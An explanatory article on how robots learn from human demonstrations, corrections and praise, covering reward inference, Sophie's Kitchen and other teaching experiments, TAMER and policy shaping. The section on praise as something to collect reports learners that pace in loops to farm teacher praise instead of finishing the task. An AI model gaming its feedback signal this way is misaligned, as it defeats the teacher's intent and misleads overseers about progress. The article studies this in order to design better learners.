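# How robots learn from human demonstration and feedback, and what they must show their teachers

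## What a robot learns from a person, and what the person needs to know about the robot

Robot learning from human teachers is a field of robotics and machine learning in which a robot learns a task from a person instead of from code that an engineer writes for that task. The person can show the robot what to do, push its arm, praise or criticise it, pick the better of two attempts, or answer its questions. The robot (or software agent) is the learner and the person is the teacher. The learner has to infer what the teacher wants from her behaviour alone. The teacher also needs to know what the learner has picked up, and often can judge this only by watching what it does.

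*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a person teaching a robot arm to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. She wants the coffee to stay away from a nearby laptop, but it is hard to manage the cup's angle, the obstacles and the distance all at once. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so her path passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot later holds the cup level but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop. It could not tell from the demonstrations whether the distance was unimportant to her or she had just shown it badly.

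Suppose she had gone wide around the laptop every time, and the robot then did the same. She would see the right motion, but until somebody moved the laptop, she couldn't tell whether the robot had learned to keep away from it or had merely copied a path that happens to lead around it.

### Copying a path and inferring a reward

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, who use a similar task with a mug, a laptop and a person at the table, describe each state by 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of the robot's gripper, the objects and the person. An action is what the robot can do next, such as a small movement of the arm. A policy is the rule by which the learner chooses an action in each state. A reward function is a numerical statement of how good each state or action is for the task, and Merker and colleagues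 write it as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of the situation:

reward = w₁ × (how upright the cup is) + w₂ × (distance from the laptop) + …

If w₂ is zero, the robot will pass the laptop at whatever distance is convenient.

A robot can learn without rewards by copying a teacher. In behavioural cloning, it treats the teacher's recorded states and actions as examples and fits a policy that produces similar actions in similar states. This works as long as the robot stays close to situations the teacher visited, but a few small errors can lead it into situations she never visited, where it has no example to follow.

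In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot infers the person's reward function from her behaviour and then looks for a policy that scores well on it. If somebody moves the laptop, a robot with the right weight on distance from it plans a path around the new position. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) say they learn rewards instead of adjusting paths for this reason, so that after a person moves the arm closer to one table, it also moves closer to a second table.

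Hwang and colleagues point out that a single demonstration can be ambiguous. A path around the laptop could mean that the teacher wants the robot to avoid the laptop, stay near the person, do both, or take curved paths. In their simulations, a preference covers five features (distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug), and each feature can count for, count against or not matter. That gives 242 different preferences, and a real kitchen has more than five features.

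More demonstrations help only up to a point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists four weaknesses of learning rewards from demonstrations. Demonstrations generally do not identify the reward robustly. The method needs a teacher who can perform the task well, and the learner struggles to do better than that teacher. Finally, people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. This last weakness seems the most awkward for robotics, because more data of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake.

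### What each kind of input can and cannot convey

A demonstration is an example of the task that the teacher performs directly, by remote control or by moving the robot's arm. The robot can learn a good deal from it because the teacher chose one path over all the others she could have taken. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates this with a small grid in which a robot has to reach a goal with a rug on the way. A demonstration that goes around the rug to the goal rules out every reward function in which being on the rug is good, a dirty rug is good, or the goal is bad.

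In a comparison, the teacher sees two attempts at a task and picks the one she prefers. She does not have to be able to do the task herself. On the same grid, a comparison rules out the reward functions in which walking on the rug is good, but it gives the learner no evidence about the goal, since both paths end there. Hwang and colleagues note that one such answer contains at most one bit of information. Singling out one of their 242 preferences would therefore take at least eight perfectly chosen comparisons with no wrong answers. In practice, they write, methods of this type often need thousands of answers to learn a single reward function.

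A correction is an intervention that changes what the robot is doing while it acts. Robot controllers have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its old plan when the person lets go. Losey and colleagues treat the push as evidence that the plan was wrong. Their robot works out the path that the person seems to want, compares it with the path it had planned, and raises the weight of every feature that scores higher on the new path. But people cannot push a jointed arm precisely. Someone who pushes the arm to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup by accident, and a robot that learns from the whole push will learn that the person likes tilted cups. Losey and colleagues reduce this unintended learning with a second rule that lets each push change only the feature the person most probably meant. This rule assumes that people correct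 one feature at a time, so it fails when someone wants to change two at once.

A person can correct a robot by changing the scene as well as by moving the robot. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person can shift an object, for instance, and the learner treats the shift as evidence about the reward.

Evaluative feedback is praise or criticism of the learner's behaviour, often given as a number. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a mapping from a piece of behaviour to a value, either plus or minus one or a score from 1 to 10. It is quick to give and needs no skill at the task, but a score of 3 doesn't show what the robot should have done instead or which part of the motion was at fault. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, so the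 same clumsy attempt might earn praise one day and criticism another. If the interface has only one button for both, the robot receives much the same signal for evaluative feedback as for guidance, which is a message about what it should do next.

Finally, the learner can query the teacher. A query may ask for any of the inputs above, and it can target what the learner is unsure about. Merker and colleagues' robot, for example, names the feature it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations with that feature in mind. But a learner can only ask about features it already represents, so a robot with no variable for steam from the coffee will never ask about steam.

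### Q-learning, or praise as a number

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards, so evaluative feedback seems to fit it without any adapter. The designer lets the teacher's praise count as reward and leaves the algorithm alone. One widely used algorithm of this type is Q-learning. It keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of how much reward will follow in the long run if the learner takes action a in state s. After every step the learner changes one entry:

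Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the learner's new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The term in brackets is the gap between what the step turned out to be worth and what the table had predicted. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap the learner closes with each update, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

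*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. If the table starts at zero and the teacher gives +1 when the robot sets the cup down, the entry for that action rises to 0.3. The next time the robot makes the move just before it, and gets no praise for that move, the move's entry rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07. Credit moves back through the task one step per visit, so a learner of this type needs many repetitions, and a human teacher may run out of patience before it has learned the task.

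The update credits r to the action the learner has just taken, which is correct only if teachers always comment on the past. A teacher who praises the robot to encourage its next move will raise the value of the previous one. Thomaz began her work by questioning this assumption, which designers had built into such systems and hardly anyone had checked.

### From an observed choice to a belief about the reward

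Treating praise as reward leaves the learner with no account of why the person gave it. The alternative is to regard every input as a choice that the person made because of what she wants, and to reason backwards from the choice. People do not always choose the best option, so the reasoning needs a rule that allows for mistakes. The usual one has the form

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value of the choice)

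where the probabilities over all the options must add up to one. A person who follows it is Boltzmann-rational: she chooses better options more often than worse ones, with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value. The number β states how reliably she does so. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit she always picks the best option. Jeon and colleagues note that the rule is widespread in psychology and economics, and they derive it from a modest premise, namely that the person's choices on average come within some margin of the best and that the modeller assumes nothing more. A wider margin means a lower β.

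Bayes' rule then turns the choice into a belief, which here means a probability for each candidate reward function:

P(reward function | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward function) × P(reward function)

In a simpler version of the cup example, there are two paths, a wide one around the laptop and a short one close to it, and two candidates, "keep away" and "be quick". The wide path is worth one point more than the short one under "keep away" and one point less under "be quick". The robot starts at fifty-fifty and sees the teacher go wide. If it assumes β = 1, it expects a teacher who wants distance to go wide 73% of the time and a teacher who wants speed to do so 27% of the time, so its belief in "keep away" rises to 73%. If it assumes β = 3, the same observation raises the belief to 95%. If it assumes β = 0, the belief stays at 50%, because a teacher who acts at random is equally likely to go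 wide under either candidate.

The sum over options matters as much as β. For a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. For a demonstration, they are all the paths the person could have taken, and the learner has to assume what those were. Jeon and colleagues apply the same idea to the off switch. A person who presses it has chosen that over doing nothing, so the learner can infer that she preferred it to stop where it was rather than carry on. They also warn that the learner never observes an implicit set of options, so it may assume the wrong set and infer the reward less accurately.

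Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, which measures how carefully the teacher attended to that feature. Each β is multiplied by the corresponding reward weight in the exponent. In the laptop problem from the opening case, if the product for "distance from the laptop" is close to zero, then either the weight is close to zero and the teacher does not care, or the β is close to zero and she was not paying attention. Any given demonstration is equally probable in both cases, so no further calculation on the same data can distinguish them. The robot needs either a new kind of evidence or a sound prior assumption.

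### Two models that can be wrong

A robot's human model is its assumption about how a teacher's aims and beliefs produce her behaviour. In the example with two paths, this model comprised the value of β, the list of options, and the premise that she chose a path for its reward. The model is misspecified when it doesn't match how the person really behaves. If she went wide because her chair was in the way, a robot with β = 3 would still become 95% confident in the wrong conclusion. According to Merker and colleagues, many existing methods treat inconsistency across demonstrations as a sign that a feature has little weight, which is the wrong inference if the teacher was busy keeping the cup upright. Jeon and colleagues, whose framework depends on a human model throughout, acknowledge that a misspecified one could leave the robot with a worse reward function than a designer would have written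 by hand.

The teacher also has a mental model, a picture of how the robot works and what it knows, which she uses to decide what to teach next and when to stop. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues describe a person who shows a robot how to insert one leg of a chair and expects it to manage the others. She does not know whether it has learned to insert legs or will break the next one. They describe the problem as a gap between what the robot has learned and what the person thinks it has learned.

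These errors are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies, but each can reinforce the other. If the robot happens to keep well away from the laptop during practice, its teacher wrongly concludes that it has learned to do so and stops demonstrating. The robot then doesn't get the evidence that would have shown its reward weight to be wrong. Some learners may even treat the lack of a correction as approval.

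Transparency is how far the robot's behaviour and signals let the teacher know what it has learned, what it is unsure of and what it will do. Habibian and colleagues distinguish implicit from explicit communication. Communication is implicit when the teacher draws her own conclusions from what the robot does as it learns. If it asks her to choose between a path that carries the chair leg towards the table and one that carries it away, she can guess that it has not learned where the leg should go. Communication is explicit when the robot turns part of its learned model into a signal for her, for example by highlighting on a screen the places it has learned to reach. Implicit communication needs no added signal but covers only the situations that come up. Explicit communication can cover more, provided the signal matches the model and the teacher reads it correctly.

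A transparent robot can still have a wrong model of its teacher. If a chair was in the way during a demonstration, the robot may mistake the chair's effect on the teacher's movements for a preference, and accurately display the resulting reward function. The display gives the teacher a chance to notice the error.

### Socially guided machine learning

The idea that a learner should help its teacher came into robotics largely through a group at the MIT Media Lab. Andrea Thomaz and her doctoral supervisor Cynthia Breazeal published a first paper on tutelage for robots in 2004, and Thomaz's thesis of May 2006 set out the programme under the name socially guided machine learning. Thomaz objected that standard machine learning already depended on a human at every stage, but that the human was an expert. The expert selected the training examples and their order, decided which features the system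 would use, defined the reward, split hard tasks into parts and judged when learning was finished. A person who buys a household robot cannot do any of this the way an engineer does, but she can teach, because people teach each other all the time.

Thomaz drew on research into how adults teach children. She took the idea of scaffolding from Lev Vygotsky and Patricia Greenfield. In scaffolding, an adult breaks a new skill into manageable steps and gives the child enough support to do what they can't yet do alone. She also used studies of parents with small children, which found that parents put the important object close to the child's face, arrange things so that the right action is within reach, and raise their demands as the child improves. Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger gave her the view that learning is part of all activity rather than a separate phase, which is roughly the opposite of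 how a system learns when it trains once on a fixed set of data.

A good teacher keeps track of what the pupil has understood, and the pupil helps by looking puzzled, looking at the thing in question or nodding. Thomaz applied this to robots. A robot that communicates its internal state, "revealing what is known and what is unclear", can guide the teacher towards the instruction it needs and so improve its own training data. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, the MIT Media Lab group's summary of the programme, describes learning as a collaboration in which the teacher guides the learner's exploration and the learner conveys its progress. The learner was also meant to have motives of its own, so that it would keep exploring when no teacher was there.

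Later work on inferring rewards is mathematically different, but some of it keeps the same priority. Losey and colleagues, citing Thomaz and Breazeal, say they want algorithms that suit the way ordinary people teach, rather than methods that coach people to give better corrections.

The analogy with children is limited. Parents are skilled at reading a baby's face, but nobody has that skill with a robot arm. A child who looks confused usually is confused, whereas a designer can give a robot any expression, including a misleading one. The research on children gives good reason to expect that a learner's signals will change how people teach it, but experiments with people are needed to test whether they do and whether the learner then learns more. Thomaz began these experiments with Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which volunteers train a simulated cook to bake a cake.

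## Observing how untrained people teach a machine

The learner in Sophie's Kitchen is a simulated cook, Sophie, standing between a shelf, a table and an oven. Five objects start on the shelf: flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. To bake a cake, Sophie has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. It can move left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use the object it is holding on another one. Sophie can hold only one object at a time, so a full solution that Thomaz lists takes 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, are disasters, after which Sophie loses a full point and starts a new attempt with everything back on the shelf.

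Sophie uses Q-learning, so it begins by trying actions more or less at random. The player can send a reward at any time by dragging the mouse up for a green bar (as far as +1) or down for a red one (as far as −1). The player can also click on an object to mark the reward as being about that object. Thomaz added this option only to see how people would use it. The algorithm ignored the clicked object and credited every reward to Sophie's last action.

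Eighteen people played. Thomaz told them that they could send Sophie feedback but could not tell it what to do. They rated their own experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, with a wide spread, so only some of them were untrained.

### Rewards for things that have not happened yet

A player who clicks on an object to comment on the past should click on the one Sophie has just used. For eight of the 18 players, fewer than half of the object messages were about that object. Thomaz also looked at rewards for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, which could hardly be comments on the past. Sophie has achieved nothing by leaving the bowl or tray there, so a player who rewards one is presumably telling Sophie to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 players did this. Several players confirmed in interviews that they had been pointing out what Sophie should use next.

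The figure counts everyone who did this at least once, so it does not show how often they did it. The option to click on objects may also have suggested the idea, although the instructions described clicking as a way to give feedback. Still, many people ignored the instructions in the same way.

Q-learning handles such a message badly. If the player rewards the bowl just after Sophie has put the eggs back on the shelf, the algorithm assigns the reward to putting the eggs down.

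Players averaged 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. Thomaz had expected it to fall as the novelty wore off, as earlier work suggested. Many players said in interviews that they gave more feedback once they saw it was helping. They also noticed that Sophie seemed to improve in jumps. Q-learning gives this impression because what Sophie has learned becomes visible only when it starts again after a failure.

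Many players tried object messages early on but later gave them up, saying that these "did not seem to be working". They were right, because the learner did not use them. As a result, players abandoned the channel that came closest to expressing what they wanted. A designer who looked only at the end of each session would have seen much less guidance than people had tried to give.

Players also praised more than they criticised, and on average 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already leaned towards praise in the first quarter, well before Sophie was doing much right, so its improvement alone doesn't explain the pattern. Thomaz suggests that people treated Sophie as a social creature in need of encouragement, and some players said they thought praise would work better. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal write more tentatively, in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*,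 that people may use reward to motivate the learner as well as to judge and guide it. The interviews make this plausible, but the study has no comparison that would separate encouragement from, say, a dislike of sending red bars. Whatever the players' reason, Sophie cannot be encouraged, and a positive reward after a wrong move makes it more likely to repeat that move.

### A channel for guidance and an "undo" for criticism

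Thomaz then changed the game so that guidance had a channel of its own. A right click on an object now draws a yellow square around it, which means "pay attention to this". Sophie waits 1.5 seconds before each action to see whether such a message arrives. If it does, Sophie picks at random among the actions that involve that object; if not, it chooses from its table of values as usual. Rewards still update the table in the ordinary way. Guidance therefore affects what Sophie tries next and leaves its record of what worked alone. (In a further version, Sophie also looked at the objects it was considering.)

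The other change was to how Sophie responds to criticism. Praise means that an action was good, but Thomaz argues that criticism means both that the action was bad and that the resulting situation needs putting right. In the "undo" version, a reward below −0.25 still lowers the value of the action, but Sophie also reverses the action if it can. For example, it puts down what it has just picked up or goes back the way it came. It cannot reverse the use of one object on another, such as adding flour to a bowl.

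Thomaz compared each new version with a rewards-only version. The guidance experiment took place in the laboratory and, judging by the statistics, had 28 players in all. The undo experiment had 97 players on the web.

| Average per player | Rewards only (laboratory) | With guidance | Rewards only (web) | With undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
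| Actions before the first success | not reported | not reported | 209 | 165 |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 | 256 | 224 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 48 | 42 |

With either change, players had about 40% fewer failures before the first cake. The drop in total actions with undo could be due to chance (p = 0.095), but the other differences are statistically significant. With guidance, Sophie also spent 72% of its time in states on or near an efficient solution, up from 60%.

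The two halves of the table do not show which change helps more, because players who could give only rewards needed 816 actions in one experiment and 256 in the other. Fewer actions also do not necessarily mean less of the teacher's time. The pauses for guidance alone could add about nine minutes over 368 actions, and Thomaz reports actions and attempts instead of minutes.

Thomaz herself also trained Sophie, ten times with guidance and ten times without, on a simpler recipe with no stirring. Guidance cut the total from about 152 actions to 93, a 39% reduction, compared with 55% for the ordinary players. The comparison is loose because the recipes differ, but the benefit clearly did not depend on the trainer having designed the system.

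Sometimes a robot should respond to criticism by carrying on rather than undoing what it did. Thomaz programmed Leonardo, a humanoid robot that learns to press buttons, to do this. If its teacher says "no" after it has performed a task, Leonardo treats the task as unfinished and waits for her to lead it through the remaining steps. Both responses treat criticism as partly about the future, and the right choice between them presumably depends on the task and on who is teaching.

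These results are good evidence about what people try to communicate when they teach a learner with one button, but much weaker evidence about how much the same changes would help a physical robot. In the game's kitchen, every action has the same effect each time, Sophie always knows where everything is, and a disaster only means starting again. A physical robot cannot undo dropping eggs on the floor. Thomaz argues that reducing failures would matter more for a robot because real hardware may not survive many of them, and this seems right. But the size of the reduction was measured in a game where most mistakes are reversible.

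### Doing a task and showing it

Sophie's players could only comment on what the learner did. A teacher giving a demonstration has more freedom, and may choose actions that inform the learner as well as accomplish the task. Somebody showing a friend how to cook chicken, for example, might wash her hands with exaggerated care. Such a teacher is pedagogic, whereas a literal teacher simply does the task well. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a literal teacher.

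Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), modelled the difference and then tested it on people. Their model starts with an observer who takes the teacher to be Boltzmann-rational and simply doing the task. From each path this observer works out a belief about the reward function by Bayes' rule. The pedagogic teacher anticipates that belief and favours the paths that would lead the observer to the truth:

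P(path | reward function) ∝ P(observer believes the reward function | path)ᵏ

The exponent k sets how hard the teacher tries to be clear. Suppose there are two routes to the right goal, and an observer would be 60% sure of the goal after seeing one and 90% sure after seeing the other. With k = 1, the teacher takes the clearer route 60% of the time (0.9 divided by 0.6 + 0.9). With k = 3, she takes it 77% of the time, and with k = 0, she picks at random.

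In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 59 people recruited online moved through a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner would do after watching their moves. If the correct goal was up and to the right, and another goal was in the lower right corner, moving right first would look like heading for the other goal. Out of three attempts per goal, people who were showing a partner entered by the more informative route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for those just doing the task. They did this even though anyone watching to the end would see which goal was correct.

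The people who were showing also zigzagged more on the way to the lower right goal, which the model had not predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to signal a direct diagonal path in a grid that didn't allow diagonal moves. If so, a learner that took the zigzag literally would have misunderstood the demonstration.

The second experiment was closer to the problem of the cup and the laptop, because the learner had to learn something that would apply to a new layout. In it, 58 people had to cross a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each color could either be safe or make them lose two points. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it to a learner took detours to step on several kinds of safe tile and often went back and forth between them. The people teaching revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with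 0.10 times for the others. Detours over safe tiles carried no penalty in this game, and both groups won about the same number of points. People may make fewer detours when they have to push a robot's arm through each one.

Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. It recovered the true rewards better from the people who were showing the task, even though it assumed they were only doing it. But the researchers had set up the algorithm so that no coloured tile could have a positive value. Without this limit, a learner given a path that circled on orange tiles might well infer that orange tiles earn points.

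People also learn better from these demonstrations. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, reanalysed the coloured-tile data and showed the 464 recorded paths to new volunteers, who judged which colours were safe. Seeing a path from someone who was showing raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.5. Telling the volunteers that the demonstrator meant to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only about 1.14. Most of the gain therefore came from what the teacher did, and a smaller part came from the observer knowing why. This is encouraging for robots, because a learner can apparently benefit from a helpful teacher without a sophisticated model of the teacher's intentions.

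### What a willing teacher leaves out

People who want to inform a learner may not know what it needs. On Ho and colleagues' grids, people could easily guess what an observer would conclude, because they would have concluded much the same, but a robot may learn in a way that no person would. In the doctoral thesis *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, which Thomaz supervised, Cakmak (2012) compared how ordinary people teach with the best possible teaching, then tried to reduce the difference by giving teachers instructions.

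One task was to teach a robot called Simon what counts as a "house" among toy objects assembled from parts. The objects had six features, three of which mattered. Simon started with 576 possible rules and dropped every rule that an example contradicted. The best sequence takes five examples:

1. Show one house. This leaves 64 rules.
2. Show another house that differs in all three features that don't matter. This leaves eight.
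3. Show three objects that are not houses, each with just one of the important features changed. These leave four rules, then two, then one.

The order of changes affects what Simon can learn from a "no". If the teacher changes two important features at once and says that the result is not a house, Simon cannot tell which change disqualified it.

Of the 24 people who taught Simon without advice, six narrowed its rules down to one, needing about 11 examples on average and several tests. Nearly all began sensibly with a house, but only two ever gave the kind of second example that removes seven-eighths of the rules, and only about a third of the counterexamples were as informative as they could have been. Fourteen people got Simon to classify every object correctly. In most of these cases more than one rule remained, but the rules differed on so few objects that the majority vote was always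 right. By then it is hard for a teacher to find those objects by testing, or even to know that there are any.

In a follow-up, 20 people taught a simulated Simon, first without advice and then again with one of two instructions. Giving people the steps above made teaching faster, but asking them to use as few examples as possible did not noticeably improve their examples. Simon's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.72 over the first five examples with the steps and 0.52 with the request to use few examples. Yet only three of the ten people who received the steps reached a single rule, and only one did so in five examples. Cakmak observed that the instructions gave people false confidence, so they tested Simon less and missed its remaining errors.

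A larger online experiment, in which 160 people taught a simulated robot to recognise types of cartoon face, gave clearer results. After as many examples as an ideal teacher would need, the robot classified 39% of faces correctly with uninstructed teachers and 82% with instructed ones. Forty-one of the 80 instructed teachers eventually taught it the exact rule, compared with 17 of the 80 uninstructed teachers. Fifty-one of the instructed teachers said they had no trouble following the instructions, but some of them had made mistakes without noticing.

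### Moving the robot's arm

These tasks still had tidy features and yes-or-no answers. Cakmak also had 34 students with no background in robotics or machine learning teach Simon by moving its arm, which caused problems that a game on a screen would not. The robot recorded the whole movement in one condition and only keyframes in the other. Keyframes are single arm positions that the teacher saves by saying "Record frame". The tasks with a definite goal included closing a box and pushing a button.

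Of the 34 people, 16 taught a successful skill using whole movements and nine did using keyframes. People using keyframes often saved the positions that mattered for the goal but forgot the ones in between that were needed to guide the arm around an obstacle. The robot then reached the goal but hit something on the way.

Surprisingly, when people taught whole movements, 15 of the 20 who gave one demonstration succeeded, but only one of the 14 who gave more did. The robot averaged each person's demonstrations, and because people moved at different speeds each time, it blended different parts of the action. In one case the averaged sweep of the arm was too short to close the box. The comparison probably exaggerates the harm of extra demonstrations, since people could watch Simon perform after each one, and those whose first attempt had worked had little reason to give another. Still, the extra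 demonstrations plainly failed to fix the problem for most people who tried them.

Cakmak tested whether instructions also help people teach with keyframes. She had 12 people teach Simon to pour and to close a box, with five minutes for each skill. Six of them first watched a video advising them to move the target around, vary the arm's positions, prefer positions near the goal and avoid collisions. Cakmak then tested each skill with the target in five different places. Success at pouring was 13% without the video and 53% with it. For closing the box, the figures were 53% and 67%. When Cakmak taught the skills herself, success was 80% for pouring and 100% for closing the box, and one of the instructed teachers matched her on both. The percentages for the two groups are rough because each had only six people.

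The instructed teachers gave fewer demonstrations in their five minutes because they stopped to think about what to show next. Some of the others had worked out their own theories. Two of the six never moved the target. One participant said they had tried to "move the right hand with minimum variance so that it learns the trajectory accurately". This was a mistake with the keyframe learner, which needed varied examples to cope with a target in a new place, but it would have been reasonable with the learner that averaged whole movements. The two learners feel much alike to a teacher holding the arm, even though they need different kinds of demonstrations.

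## Experiments on what praise and criticism mean

Sophie, the simulated cook, treated a player's praise as reward and tried to collect as much of it as possible. A learner could instead treat praise as a judgement to predict, as evidence that it had chosen the right action, or as a sign that it had done better than usual. Researchers have built algorithms on all of these interpretations, and the choice matters because the same praise can lead one learner to finish a task and another to walk in circles.

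### Praise as something to collect

An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor from Q-learning. At γ = 1 a distant reward counts as much as an immediate one, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

Suppose a teacher wants a robot to cross a room to a table, and the attempt ends when it gets there. She gives +1 for every step towards the table and −0.5 for every step back. If the robot steps back and then forward again, it returns to the same place but gains 0.5. With γ = 1, it does best by pacing back and forth forever, since it can earn no more praise once it arrives. A bonus for arriving, however large, would not help, because the robot can always collect it later.

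A lower discount factor can remove the problem. When the robot is one step from the table, arriving at once is worth 1. Stepping back, stepping forward and then arriving is worth −0.5 + γ + γ², which is 1.21 at γ = 0.9 and 0.81 at γ = 0.75. The robot therefore puts off arriving at γ = 0.9 but goes straight to the table at γ = 0.75. At γ = 0.99, the teacher could get the robot to finish only by making the last step worth about 25 times as much as any other.

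Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), noticed that everyone who had trained learners on human praise had used lower discount factors than is usual in reinforcement learning, apparently without remarking on it. One controller for a prosthetic arm had a discount factor of 0.99, which looks high, but it took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value. Knox and Stone suspected that higher values failed because people praise more than they criticise, which makes it likely that a learner can keep collecting reward by repeating a loop of actions.

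Knox and Stone first took 19 models of human reward, each learned from one person's feedback while teaching a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. They trained new learners on each model with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1, and cut off any attempt after 400 steps. Learners performed as badly as possible with all 19 models at γ = 1, and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Yet with every model, the learner collected more predicted praise per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failures, and in all five the learner was going round in loops.

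The 19 people had originally taught a learner with γ = 0, so they never had a chance to react to the looping. A second experiment gave 42 people that chance. Each taught a robot on a screen to find its way through a grid with walls, using one of five discount factors, until it had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. With only seven to ten people per group, the difference between 0 and 0.7 could be due to chance, but the difference between 0 and 1 is very unlikely to be (p = 0.0006). Some people tried to adapt. One teacher of a learner with γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 people, including half of those who criticised more than they praised, gave feedback that created at least one loop a learner with γ = 1 would gain reward by repeating.

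A learner that looks ahead is still useful, because it can plan another route if someone blocks its usual one, and it may find a better solution than the teacher knows. In a later article, *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone kept this ability by changing the task so that it no longer ends at the goal. If the robot goes back to the start after reaching the table and can earn praise again, it loses nothing by arriving. They report that with this change, people successfully taught learners with high discount factors. The change worked less well when the learner mostly updated its estimates for situations close to its current one, as a learner with a large real-world problem might have to.

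### Praise as a judgement to predict

Knox and Stone's own system, TAMER, dates from 2009 and avoids loops by never adding praise up. It works as follows:

1. The learner acts, and the teacher may respond with a number f.
2. The learner divides f among its most recent actions, because people take time to react.
3. It adjusts H(s, a), its prediction of how the teacher will respond to action a in state s, so as to reduce the squared error [f − H(s, a)]².
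4. In the next state it takes the action with the highest predicted response.

In the example with the table, H is +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so the robot always steps forward. This is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 0, and it is reasonable if the teacher has already thought about where each action leads. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) argues that a person watching the learner has some idea of the long-term effects of its actions and comments promptly and often, whereas a task's built-in reward may come rarely and late.

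The learner then depends entirely on the teacher's foresight. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) notes that TAMER neither plans ahead nor explores methodically. A robot that has learned which step pleases its teacher at each point in the room has not learned that she wants it to reach the table, so it has no basis for choosing another route if a chair blocks the way. Later versions include a planner that sums the predicted responses, with γ close to 1. This lets the robot look ahead, but it can also bring back the loops, so Knox and Stone also changed the task.

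### Praise as evidence that an action is right

A learner can also regard "right" and "wrong" as fallible answers to the question of which action is correct. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), a paper with Thomaz among its authors, assume that the teacher knows the correct action and that her feedback agrees with it with probability C, her consistency. For each action in each state, the learner keeps a running difference d, the number of times she has praised the action minus the number of times she has criticised it. Then

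P(action is right) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

With C = 0.8, one net "right" gives a probability of 0.80, two give 0.94 and three give 0.98. A "wrong" cancels a "right". If C is 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5 whatever the teacher does, because her feedback is no better than a coin toss. If C is 0.2, praise counts against the action.

The learner also has its own experience of the task, from whatever rewards the task provides. It combines this experience with the teacher's feedback by multiplying their probabilities that each action is best, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the learner's own experience gives the first only a 30% chance of being best. If the teacher's feedback gives that action 94%, the combined figure is 87%. With more evidence of its own, the learner could override the teacher's feedback. This differs in practice from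 TAMER, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies as replacing the task's reward, while policy shaping leaves the reward alone and acts on the policy.

Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They compared it with several other methods, including one that turns feedback into extra reward, and scored each by its gain over a learner with no teacher, as a share of the best possible result. When the teacher commented on every action and was always right, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while extra reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When she commented on only one action in ten, extra reward made the Pac-Man learner considerably worse than having no teacher (−0.47), and policy shaping made almost no difference (−0.01). When she commented on half the actions and was right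 80% of the time, a method that used feedback to bias the choice of action did better than policy shaping in Pac-Man, scoring 0.25 to its 0.13.

The teacher in these tests was a program that behaved as the formula assumes a teacher will. It gave feedback without delay and made errors at random, at a rate the learner had been given. The method can do badly when the value of C is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) describes simulations in which fixing C at 0.8 severely harmed learning when the teachers' true reliability was higher or lower. Estimating C for each teacher helped. A teacher who was always wrong then became as useful as one who was always right, because the learner could reverse her answers. It seems doubtful that many real teachers are wrong so consistently.

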